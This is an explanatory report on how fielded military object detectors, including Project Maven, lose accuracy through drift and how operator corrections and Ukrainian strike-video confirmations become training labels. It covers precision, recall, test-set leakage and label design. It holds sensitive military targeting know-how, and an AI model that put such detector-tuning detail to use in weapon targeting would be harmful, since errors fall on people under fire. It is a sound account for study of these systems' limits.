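# Operator feedback and continual relabeling in fielded military detectors

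## Detectors, labels and the retraining loop

Armed forces collect more imagery from drones, satellites and other sensors than their analysts can watch, so they use machine-learning models called detectors to find and mark vehicles, ships, aircraft and people in it. When an analyst or operator corrects a detector's mistake, engineers can use the correction to train the next version, a cycle called the feedback loop. The Pentagon's flagship program of this kind, Project Maven, began on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which ordered a data-labeling effort and object-detection software for drone video.

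In an illustrative pass through the loop, a drone films a tree line. In one frame of the video, the detector draws a box around a vehicle and attaches the word "truck" and a score of 0.71. A reviewer, who may be any analyst or operator checking the output, zooms in, makes out a turret under the branches and changes "truck" to "tank". The software stores the frame with the box's coordinates and the new name. This stored information is a label, the recorded answer for an image, which engineers use to train or test a model. Some weeks later, they retrain the detector on a dataset containing this label and many thousands of others. They compare the new version's errors with the old version's on images kept out of training. If the new version does better, they send it to the units, where it may correctly identify the next tank under branches.

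One label seldom changes a model much, and nothing guarantees that the reviewer was right to call the shape a turret. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for US commanders, compared the model to an entry-level analyst whom humans teach "on a regular basis", according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort*. The comparison is limited because a detector, unlike a junior analyst, can't ask why a shape is a turret. It receives only the image and the recorded answer, so nothing in the training data distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one.

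### Boxes, scores and errors

The box is a rectangle around the object. The class is the name the detector gives the object, usually from a list that the developers fixed in advance. According to the Department of Defense, Maven's early work concentrated on 38 classes, chosen largely for the fight against the Islamic State. The score is the detector's confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. It ranks detections from stronger to weaker, but a score of 0.71 does not necessarily mean a 71% chance of being right. Finding out how often detections near 0.71 are correct requires comparing them with labels.

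Detectors produce many weak detections, so the software hides those that score below a threshold. The output can still be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a detection where there is no target of the stated class, and a missed target is a real target that the detector does not mark. The tank in the example was both a false alarm for "truck" and a missed target for "tank".

Two ratios summarize these errors:

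Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

Recall = correct detections ÷ all real targets

Suppose a set of test images contains 50 tanks and the detector, with its threshold at 0.5, draws 40 boxes marked "tank". If 32 of them sit on tanks, precision is 32/40, or 80%, and recall is 32/50, or 64%. There are 8 false alarms and 18 missed tanks. Here is the same detector on the same images at other thresholds, again with illustrative numbers:

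| Threshold | Boxes shown | Correct | False alarms | Missed tanks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 18 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 31 | 95% | 38% |

The rows show the same trained model at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold finds more tanks but also produces more false alarms, so the best row depends on how serious each kind of error is. An analyst reviewing stored footage may accept 30 false alarms to find eight more tanks, but an operator watching a live screen probably won't.

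Precision and recall are each close to meaningless when quoted alone. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) tried a dozen ready-made detectors on pedestrians and cyclists in fisheye traffic-camera images. The detector with the highest precision, 68%, found under 2% of the people. Another found 31% of them with a precision of 0.8%, or about 120 false alarms for each correct box.

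Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, give a less extreme case, closer to military use. They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. They set its threshold on a location reserved for that purpose, then ran it on locations it had never trained on. With a target of 0.5 false alarms per frame, it found 45.1% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per frame. With a target of 1.0, it found 53.1% and raised 1.68. Both false alarm rates were well over target, so the thresholds tuned on one location did not carry over to the others.

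Programmes also need a rule for how closely a detector's box must match the labeled box to count as correct. A common rule uses intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Feedback-driven object detection and iterative model improvement for accurate annotations* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2024) sets the threshold at 0.5, a usual choice. Two boxes of equal size score exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its length, which is four pixels on a tank 12 pixels long. Venkat and Anjali, working with images of people only a few pixels across, count a hit when the detection's centre falls inside the labeled box enlarged by 1.5 pixels on each side. They count a second detection on the same person as a duplicate, not a false alarm. Anyone comparing precision figures from two programmes needs to know that both used the same rule.

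Precision is also easier than recall for a unit in the field to estimate. A reviewer who checks the detector's boxes produces an estimate of precision as a by-product, but estimating recall requires someone to search whole frames for targets the detector did not box.

### Training data and the reference test set

During training, the software runs the model on a labeled image, measures how far the output is from the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It does this for each image in the dataset, usually many times over. A model can score very well on these images by memorizing their backgrounds, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new images. Developers therefore keep a separate set of labeled images, the reference test set, out of training and use it to compare versions of the model. They usually hold back another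 set, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the threshold.

It is easy to get this separation wrong with video. Neighbouring frames from a drone that films 30 a second are nearly identical. A random split can put frame 1,000 in the training set and frame 1,001 in the test set, so the test mostly measures memory. Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025), in *Find the Leak, Fix the Split*, warn that such leakage inflates the scores of detectors trained on video. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, looked for it in VisDrone, a widely used benchmark of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos, and found that random splits left large numbers of near-duplicates on both sides. Grouping similar images before the split removed 98.5% of the leakage.

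Having frames from the same recording block in both training and test data made a large difference to the score in one of Venkat and Anjali's comparisons. The published split of HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 thermal drone frames, has frames from every block in both. Their small detector found 32.7% of people on that split, at a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in ten frames, and 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. They call the comparison exploratory because they had inferred the blocks from frame numbers and had picked one of the detector's settings using frames from blocks that were supposed to stay unseen. The second flaw probably raised the lower figure, if anything, since recall was 10.4% with the setting chosen properly. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), a driving study, gradually added leaked images to a clean split. Each of the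 first two steps, to 10% and then 20% leakage, raised the detector's summary scores by more than 12%.

The remedy is to put all the data from one flight or place in either the training set or the test set. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) describes a dataset split by scene, so that no clips from the same or similar scenes fall into different subsets. A military feedback loop needs this precaution for as long as corrections keep arriving. They arrive in clumps, and one sortie over one tree line can yield hundreds of nearly identical frames. Somebody has to assign the whole sortie to training or testing before anyone samples frames from it, and check each new batch against the existing reference test set.

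Even a clean test set measures performance only under the conditions it includes. Venkat and Anjali recount that Manzini and Murphy ran two detection methods on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman, and neither produced a useful lead. One was a detector that had scored 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on a mountain-search benchmark. In the real search, it missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people.

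### The stages of the loop

Programmes divide the work differently, but the loop has seven stages, and each one hands something to the next.

| Stage | What happens | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Reviewers confirm, reject or correct detections | A log of their decisions, with the frames |
| Selection | People or an algorithm choose the frames worth annotating | A short queue of frames |
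| Labeling | Annotators turn the queue into finished boxes and class names | A new version of the training data |
| Training | Engineers retrain the detector on old and new labels | A candidate model |
| Testing | Engineers score the candidate and the current model on the reference test set | Scores, and a decision to release or reject |
| Release | Units receive the approved model and its threshold | A numbered version in use |
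| Monitoring | Staff watch for drift, a change over time that makes the model less accurate | Warnings, and fresh frames for review |

The review log needs more work before it can be used as training data. A reviewer who changes one box to "tank" has not labeled the other vehicles in the frame, and may have had two seconds to decide. Not everything in the log is used, either. In their test of the traffic-camera system, Bogdoll and colleagues kept only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists, which discarded 99.34% of the incoming stream. They then labeled 100 frames, which more than doubled their number of labeled people and cyclists.

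Small versions of the loop work. Tenckhoff and colleagues built one for box detectors in which the model proposes boxes, a person moves, deletes or adds some, and the model retrains on the corrected images. The software saves each version so that users can compare them and go back to an earlier one. In a test on 200 photographs of crop rows, in batches of ten, the average overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones rose from 0.68 in the first batch to 0.83 in the last. Correcting the model's boxes took up to 53.82% less time than drawing them all by hand. The geospatial company Element 84 ran five rounds of a similar loop to pick out cars in aerial imagery of Potsdam. Its engineers had labeled only about 4.5% of the training scene by the end, and they scored every round on a separate scene. Conditions were favorable in both cases, because the plants and parked cars were in plain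 view and anyone who doubted a label could look again.

### Where the flywheel came from, and what war changes

People who sell or build such loops often call them data flywheels. The metaphor began in management writing and had nothing to do with data. In *Escape Velocity*, Jim Collins recalls teaching "the flywheel effect" to Jeff Bezos and other Amazon executives in the autumn of 2001. He argued that a company becomes great through many efforts rather than one decisive action, much as a heavy wheel gathers speed over many pushes.

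Amazon later applied the phrase to machine learning. In Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns*, an Amazon author explains that customers' use of a system generates data, the data improve the algorithms, and the better service brings more use. Much of the labeling is free. If a customer interrupts Alexa, rephrases the request and lets the second answer play, the software can infer what the first answer should have been.

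Carmakers adopted the idea too, and Bogdoll and colleagues trace large-scale data engines, another name for these loops, to autonomous driving. In October 2015 Elon Musk told reporters that each driver using Tesla's Autopilot was in effect an "expert trainer" for it (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). "When one car learns something, they all learn it," Musk said. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition very close to the military one, in which model errors and labeling errors found in service are sent back for relabeling, and the model is retrained and redeployed. (Relabeling means changing existing labels, or adding new ones, after a model is in the field.) Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current example. Software flags poor driving in the fleet's records,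 and the company generates better alternatives as training data and tests the result in a simulator. Waymo releases the new version only once it has found no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

*Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* points out that when a firm contracts out its algorithm, the extra data from users can change the provider's incentive to keep improving the algorithm. Armed forces that buy detectors from contractors have the same problem.

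War adds harder problems because a detector's user often never learns whether it was right. Customers repeat a request when Alexa gets it wrong, and a car's developers can see whether it got through the junction. But a vehicle under trees may drive off, or a strike may leave wreckage that nobody will inspect. The reviewer's "tank" label then stays in the dataset as a second opinion based on the same few pixels.

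Tank crews, unlike the pedestrians Waymo's cameras detect, also have good reason to evade detection. When they hear a drone, they may hang nets, park under cover or put out decoys, so last month's corrections may not match how vehicles look now.

The data also have to reach the engineers who retrain the detector. Fehrenbacher noted that Tesla's cars sent their driving data to the company over an always-on wireless connection. A small drone's radio carries only a fraction of one video stream, according to Venkat and Anjali, and sending just the 16 most promising image crops took 154 KB per frame. Jamming reduces that capacity further, and secrecy rules may keep footage on a unit's own network even when the radio could send it. Engineers elsewhere may then retrain the detector without the corrected frames, which are still on a laptop near the front.

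## Why detectors lose accuracy after fielding

Until those frames reach the engineers, the detector in the field stays exactly as it was when it was released. Its accuracy falls because new photographs, or the things in them, stop resembling the training data. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a 2026 book on Project Maven, describes "algorithmic drift" as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate "with usage over time". Usage itself doesn't reduce accuracy, because a detector run repeatedly on the same photograph will draw the same box with the same score each time.

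A detector can lose accuracy because the images change while the targets stay the same, as when snow falls on a tank park. The mix of targets can also change, as when an armoured column pulls out and leaves only trucks behind. Finally, the same appearance can come to indicate something different, as when a shape that used to be a working tank is now, more often than not, a burnt-out hull.

Statisticians distinguish these cases by which probabilities change. Let x be an image and y its correct label. Snow changes P(x), the frequency of each kind of image, but not P(y | x), the chance that a label is correct given the image, because a snow-covered tank is still a tank. This is called covariate shift. A withdrawal changes P(y), the frequency of each label, while the remaining tanks look the same as before. This is called label shift. In concept drift, the correct label for the same image changes,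 so P(y | x) changes even if tanks are as common as before.

### Images, targets and meanings

A detector learns to rely on any pattern that separates targets from background in its training images. For a vehicle in desert footage, the pattern might be a dark, hard-edged rectangle on pale ground. Snow hides some of the edges and jungle darkens the ground, so the pattern weakens although the vehicle is the same. Even tiny differences between images can be enough to make a detector miss an object. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven's first models in Somalia produced boxes that flickered on and off because the software assessed each video frame separately and picked out an object in one still but not in the next.

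Fog, rain, snow and darkness all degrade optical and infrared sensors in Ukraine, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. At sea, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera, Manson told The Wire China in June 2026. A new camera can reduce accuracy as much as new weather, since it may change the resolution, colours and viewing angle all at once.

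The mix of targets changes when an army moves to a new area or the war itself changes. Maven's early list of 38 classes suited the fight against the Islamic State, but five years later the US Army was using Maven to look for Russian armour outside Kyiv. A detector trained on far more trucks than tanks tends to label a doubtful shape as a truck, which was usually right in Iraq but often wrong outside Kyiv.

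A change of meaning is harder to handle because it can make old labels misleading. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. If "tank" is the only class available, a detector that marks a wreck as a tank is correct under the labeling rules, but its output doesn't help a commander decide whether to fire again.

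Decoys can also make a detector less accurate after fielding. CSIS reports that both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Once these are common, an outline that used to indicate a tank could be either a tank or an inflatable, and the image may not contain enough detail to tell which. CSIS also says that AI software counters decoys that deceive the human eye, but that it needs continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate. Crews alter real vehicles too. A tank under a welded shell of sheet metal can look like a shed from above, so a detector that learned from older training data to ignore sheds may miss it.

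A deployment usually changes more than one of these things at once. Moving a detector from Afghanistan to the Philippines, for example, changes the background, the vehicles and how many there are. These simultaneous changes make the published field figures hard to interpret.

### What the field percentages measure

According to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), Maven models had a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against dense jungle instead of bare, dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the Philippine figure was "30 percent accuracy or lower" and that the objects were different as well as the background.

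Neither account defines success or accuracy. The figure could be recall, precision, or the share of objects the model named correctly after somebody had pointed them out. A hypothetical detector that finds 70 of 100 people while raising 300 false alarms has a recall of 70% and a precision of 19%, and its makers could truthfully call either one its success rate.

The Ukrainian figures have the same gap. Manson told The Wire China that "detection scores" there collapsed to between 10% and 30%, and began to recover after the vendors retrained their algorithms on fresh satellite images of Russian tanks. "Score" may also mean the model's own confidence here. Manson doesn't say how far the scores came back, but the recovery is decent evidence that the training data had been the problem.

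Manson had published earlier figures in Bloomberg in 2024, putting human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at 84% and Maven at about 60%. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the 60% as how often Maven correctly identified a tank in good weather, and gives 30% for snow. This appears to be recall, which does not count false alarms. The comparison with human analysts is also unreliable unless they and Maven worked on the same images with similar time to look. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% unless the Corps ran its own test.

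Two other Maven figures are easier to interpret. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the same book, reports that more than half of the detections in the early Somali deployment were incorrect, so precision was below 50%. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, reviewers would have to dismiss 10,000 incorrect detections in a search of 1,000 square kilometres. Neither figure shows how many targets Maven missed.

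Nearly everything public about Maven's accuracy in the field comes from one reporter. Kraus raises the possibility that her sources sometimes gave her a curated view. But sources with a programme to defend had little reason to invent a drop in accuracy to 30%, so the direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size.

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quoted Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, on a test of an experimental target recognition model. Testers first gave the model data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight overhead. After the switch, the model "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said.

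The 90% was the model's confidence in its answers, about three-quarters of which were wrong, not a measured accuracy that later fell to 25%. The article reports that the model performed well under the original conditions, but gives no accuracy figure for them and no number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change made the model perform worse.

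Simpson blamed the training data for both the errors and the overconfidence. This is plausible because a detector learns its confidence scores in the same training as its bounding boxes, and a set of oblique views would not have taught the model to score vertical views lower. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. Armed forces are prone to it because they often have a lot of one type of imagery, such as overhead video, and very little of anything else.

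### A controlled test on ships

In *Effects of Model Drift on Ship Detection Models*, a 2024 study at University College Dublin with the computer maker Dell, Agarwal, Vo and colleagues isolated the effect of blur on a detector's accuracy. They trained YOLOv5, a standard detector, on clear images from LEVIR-Ship, a public set of 3,896 medium-resolution satellite images. Then they blurred the test images by increasing amounts and ran the same model on each version. Because the ships and their positions did not change, any loss of accuracy came from the blur.

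The main measure was average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the labeled box was at least 0.5.

| Size of blur filter (pixels) | Average precision | Detections scoring at least 0.25 | Mean confidence of those detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.777 | 603 | 0.606 |
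| 5 × 5 | 0.561 | 485 | 0.606 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.417 | 388 | 0.579 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.304 | 311 | 0.535 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.197 | 222 | 0.480 |

The heaviest blur removed about three-quarters of the average precision. The lightest blur is more worrying in practice because average precision fell by 28% while mean confidence did not change. This may be partly because the mean includes only detections that score at least 0.25. When blur pushes a ship's score below that threshold, the ship drops out of the average instead of lowering it.

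The number of detections fell by about a fifth. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that both numbers could help reveal drift without new labels, but a naval unit that saw a fifth fewer detections might just as reasonably conclude that some ships had left the area.

Agarwal and colleagues call their blur a synthetic form of concept drift, but in the terms used above, only the images changed, and the correct answer for each image stayed the same. They also present the work as preliminary. Blur simulates haze or a dirty lens reasonably well, but it poorly represents a new coastline or a different season.

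Venkat and Anjali's tests on unfamiliar mountain locations are more realistic but less controlled. The extra false alarms show that a change of location reduces accuracy, but not which difference is responsible, because terrain, light and the number of people can all vary between two mountainsides.

### The same detector with fewer targets

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, can fall sharply even when the model and the appearance of the targets haven't changed. For example, a hypothetical detector searches satellite images cut into 10,000 tiles. It finds the target in 80% of the tiles that hold one and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles. In the first week, 1% of the tiles hold a target. After most of the enemy unit withdraws, only 0.1% do, and precision falls from about 45% to about 7%.

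| | Before the withdrawal | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a target | 100 | 10 |
| Targets found | 80 | 8 |
| Targets missed | 20 | 2 |
| Empty tiles | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 100 |
| All detections | 179 | about 108 |
| Precision | 45% | 7% |

The general formula, where s is the share of tiles with a target and f is the share of empty tiles that raise a false alarm, is:

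Precision = (recall × s) ÷ (recall × s + f × (1 − s))

Recall is still 80%. False alarms depend on how much empty ground the detector searches, which has increased slightly. But the reviewers used to confirm almost half the boxes, and now they reject more than nine in ten. They would have good reason to report that the detector had broken, yet an engineer who tested it on the old reference test set would find nothing wrong.

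The confidence scores also become inaccurate. If detections with a score of 0.7 were right 70% of the time in the first week, their odds of being right were 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, if the odds that a tile holds a target then fall tenfold, the odds that a detection with that score is right also fall tenfold, to 0.7 to 3, or about a 19% chance.

If Maven's "success rate" was precision, rarer targets alone could have caused the whole drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines, even if the jungle had no effect. The illustrative detector has a precision of about 70% when one tile in 35 holds a target and about 30% when one in 190 does. Manson describes algorithms that couldn't recognize the objects they were shown, so rarer targets probably don't explain the whole drop, but the two percentages aren't enough to rule that out.

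Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could also make the detector miss more targets. To get back to 45% precision while still finding eight of the ten targets, the detector could produce only about ten false alarms on its 9,990 empty tiles, a tenth of the earlier rate. If the higher threshold also cut recall to 50%, the reviewers would see 15 boxes, five of them correct, and five targets would go unmarked. The threshold can be changed the same day, without retraining.

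### Seasons return, new equipment does not

Snow returns each winter, and labels from one Ukrainian winter are still correct the next, so engineers benefit from keeping them and training on all seasons together, or from holding a winter model in reserve. They have to avoid a summer update that makes the detector less accurate on snow, a problem known as forgetting. Night, fog and dust also recur, but over hours or days. Retraining can't keep up with changes that fast, so a fielded detector must already be able to handle all of these conditions.

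The archive has no images of new equipment, so someone has to collect them. According to CSIS, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone to train on, and then updates its stations remotely. Images of a new armoured vehicle could take longer to collect, because it may appear only twice in a month, whereas drones are noisy and fly within range of the sensors. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*.

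Militaries can collect some of this data before a war. In 2023, the US began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them, Manson told The Wire China. The resulting model picked out a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She said accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. Peacetime photographs also can't show equipment that crews add in the first month of fighting.

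Some changes also require annotators to relabel old images. If commanders now need to know which tanks are intact, the label "tank" is no longer specific enough, and annotators have to go back through the archive and separate intact tanks from damaged ones. By contrast, when crews fit cages to their tanks, the old photographs of bare tanks are still labeled correctly, and engineers only have to add photographs of tanks with cages.

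A change of region falls somewhere in between. Forces that leave a desert may well return to one, so the desert images are worth keeping. Conditions change even from one winter to the next. By the second winter, the tanks in the snow may have cages on their roofs, and a unit that reinstalled last winter's model would regain its accuracy on snow but miss the tanks with cages.

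## Turning reviewers' corrections into training labels

Before a detector can learn from photographs of tanks with cages, someone has to label them, and the people best placed to do so may already be looking at them. Maven Smart System, the software through which US commands use Maven's detections, displays a yellow box around a possible target in live video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that analysts remain responsible for validating these detections and that the software makes the check quick. But an analyst in the middle of a mission is deciding whether the object in the box matters, while the engineers need to know what the object is. The answers to these two questions often differ and are easy to confuse in a log of clicks.

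### What each action yields

| Reviewer's action | Label it yields | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | An object of the stated class, roughly inside the box | Whether the outline is exact |
| Reject as wrong | No object of the stated class in the box | Whether the box holds something else |
| Change the class | An object of the new class in the box | Whether the outline is exact |
| Redraw the box | An exact outline | Whether the reviewer also checked the class |
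| Add a missed object | A new box and class | Whether the frame holds other missed objects |
| Ignore | None | Everything |

An accepted box is stronger evidence that the object is there than that the box fits it closely. An operator in a hurry has no reason to adjust a box that is slightly out of place but looks about right. Engineers who want tight boxes need an annotator to check and correct the accepted ones.

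Rejection causes more trouble, because one button can cover several meanings. For example, a reviewer looking for air-defence launchers may click "reject" on a correctly detected truck just to clear the screen. If the software stores that click as "nothing here", the next version of the detector will train on the picture of the truck as if it were empty ground. The same can happen with a friendly vehicle, or with a tank that another analyst has already reported. Separate buttons for "wrong" and "not needed" would prevent most of this, though reviewers would have to think a little more about each click. Even "wrong" rules out only the proposed class, since an object mislabeled as a truck may be a bus.

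An ignored box should yield no label, because the reviewer may have agreed with it and moved on, or never looked at it. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a shooting game, where players act on only a fraction of the targets they recognize, so a ship they don't shoot at may still be relevant.

In a hypothetical hour, a detector shows 100 boxes marked "vehicle". The reviewer accepts 30, rejects 10 as wrong and leaves 60 alone, of which 40 do contain vehicles. The correction rate among the boxes the reviewer judged is 10 in 40, or 25%. Counting the untouched boxes as rejected would raise it to 70%. The effect on training is worse, because engineers who keep only the accepted boxes will label 30 vehicles correctly and treat the other 40 as background.

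*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) explains that standard detector training assumes any region without a box is background, so an object that nobody boxed gives the detector a confusing signal. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes how boxed examples of a class push the model to detect that class, while unboxed examples push it to suppress those detections.

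Engineers can avoid the conflict by marking doubtful areas as "ignore regions", which training does not treat as background. *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021) tested this on everyday photographs, with 30 labeled examples of each new class. Its software found further examples automatically and used ignore regions to cover detections it could not verify. The ignore regions raised average precision on the new classes by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale. Results may differ on drone footage, but the fix takes little work and the same reasoning applies.

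Some annotation tools have the opposite default. In the crop-row software that Tenckhoff and colleagues built, a box that users leave alone stays in the training data. They could reasonably treat an untouched box as correct because their annotators went through each image to label it. An operator following one vehicle across a live screen may not have checked the rest of the frame, so an untouched box there doesn't imply agreement.

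### Labels inferred from what soldiers do

Alexa's developers infer a correct answer from a customer's second attempt, and US Army researchers have looked for similar signals in soldiers' behaviour. Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020) named this approach opportunistic sensing in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*. It means collecting training data from tasks soldiers already perform, without adding new tasks or making soldiers worse at their existing ones.

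A rifle's movements are one possible source of training labels. *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* (Tweedell, 2022) describes Army Research Laboratory experiments in which soldiers aimed at electronic silhouettes, tracked them and switched between them while motion sensors recorded how the rifle moved. A classifier sorted the movements into six categories, including static aiming, tracking and firing, with 95% accuracy.

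That figure measures how well the software recognized what the soldier was doing, not how often the soldier was aiming at a real target or how often a detector trained on the result would be right. Steady tracking suggests that something worth watching is near the aim point, but it doesn't provide a class name or a bounding box. Soldiers also aim at windows where they expect somebody to appear. An abstract published by DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, extends the idea to vehicle crews' use of fire-control screens, where selections might be more explicit than the motion of a rifle.

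Li and colleagues treat such signals as labels from unreliable annotators. In their game, players shot at enemy ships among friendly ones and were penalized heavily for hitting a friendly ship, so a shot was good evidence of an enemy. The software combined the shots with electrical brain signals recorded as players looked at each ship, and updated its estimate of each source's reliability during the game. When the enemy's appearance changed without warning, the version that used both sources readapted 14.7 seconds faster than one that used shots alone. Few infantry units will wear electrodes, but the same weighting would work with any two sources of evidence.

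### A simulated mission with ten subjects

A US Army-linked experiment tried a compromise between inferring labels and asking for them. During a simulated mission, ten subjects marked only the video frames in which targets of three classes first appeared. They did the slower work of marking each target's location in those frames during a brief after-action review.

The researchers had trained their detector, built with the open-source package Detectron2, on one class of target, and then retrained it on examples of a new class that the subjects had marked. With as few as eight images, average precision on unseen test images of the new class reached 85.6 out of 100, counting an overlap of at least 0.5 as a match. Average recall, which is usually averaged over increasingly strict overlap thresholds, was 42.5. In a shorter run of ten minutes, or 600 training steps, the scores were 58.3 and 27.5.

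The researchers also expanded the training set 192-fold with altered copies of the images that hid random patches or showed the target only through small openings. This improved the ratio of hits to false alarms. On partly hidden and small targets, average precision was between 80 and 100, and average recall was 80.

The experiment is good evidence that people can produce usable labels by marking targets during a mission and reviewing them later, but weak evidence about how many images a unit in the field would need. It used eight images, far fewer than the 10,000 that a single Maven algorithm might need. However, it added a class to a working detector in a simulation, where targets and backgrounds probably vary far less than they do outdoors. Marking targets was also the subjects' mission. Somebody under fire would mark fewer targets and might remember less at the review.

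### Confirmation by another sensor or by strike video

Sometimes better evidence turns up after the reviewer has decided. Vice Adm. Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that the object analysts must identify in a satellite image takes up about 0.02% of the field of view. He wanted several overlapping sources behind each positive identification. Whitworth was talking about targeting, but a radar image or ground photograph that shows what a vehicle was can also determine its training label.

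It is difficult to match a detection to a second sensor's later observation. A truck doing 40 km/h covers ten kilometres in 15 minutes, so a sensor that passes over after that time may be looking at another truck. If it finds an empty field, the first label may still have been right.

Ukraine collects video confirmations of drone strikes on a very large scale. Its ePoints scheme gives drone units points for verified strikes, which they spend on equipment. According to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, troops upload the footage to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, check it. The Defence Ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day.

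Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the scheme's verified strikes as a unique dataset that already supports AI model training. Averre reports that Avengers Labs, a training platform from DELTA's developers, holds around five million annotated images for target recognition, most of them from DELTA. But DELTA also takes in live drone feeds, so one can't tell from the total how many of the images began as verified strikes.

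The checks are stricter than a click on a live screen. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In the case it describes, the attack drone's picture cut out on arrival and a surveillance drone filmed the result. Analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that they sort strikes into "hit" and "destroyed". According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a destroyed tank then earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

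Reviewed strike footage could be valuable for training a detector that can't tell a tank from a wreck. The frames before the strike ought to show a working tank, and the frames after it a damaged or destroyed one. Somebody still has to draw the bounding boxes, because a reviewer's verdict on points doesn't include any.

But a soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units would deliberately attack vehicles that were already disabled, to earn more points. In those videos, the supposed working tank is already wrecked in the first frame. Dymytro also said units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. If two drones filmed a disputed strike, it could enter the archive twice, and one video could end up in the training data and the other in the reference test set.

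Strike video is also a biased sample of the battlefield. Pilots have no reason to upload an attack on a bush, so the scheme yields few confirmed false alarms, and it can't confirm a target that nobody attacked. The labels come late, after the upload, the check in Kyiv and the drawing of boxes. This delay matters little for an old type of truck but more for a new modification, such as a cage that crews began welding onto their vehicles last week.

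### What to store with each label

A box and a class name are enough to train on, but they aren't enough to find out later why a label is wrong. The earlier example of a tank that the detector called a truck might leave this record, with illustrative entries:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Frame 41,207, unaltered | Ties the box to exact pixels |
| Time and place | 6 March, 14:32, grid reference | Keeps a sortie together and allows later matching |
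| Sensor | Thermal camera, 900 m altitude | Reveals gaps when a unit changes cameras |
| Model version | 4.2, threshold 0.5 | Separates current mistakes from ones already fixed |
| Model's proposal | "Truck", 0.71, box coordinates | Allows a check of confidence against results |
| Decision | Class changed to "tank" | Supplies the label, with a reason for any rejection |
| Who decided | Reviewer 118, imagery analyst | Lets engineers trace one person's repeated errors |
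| How sure | "Probable" | Sends doubtful labels to a second reviewer |
| Saw the proposal first | Yes | Marks a decision that the detector may have influenced |

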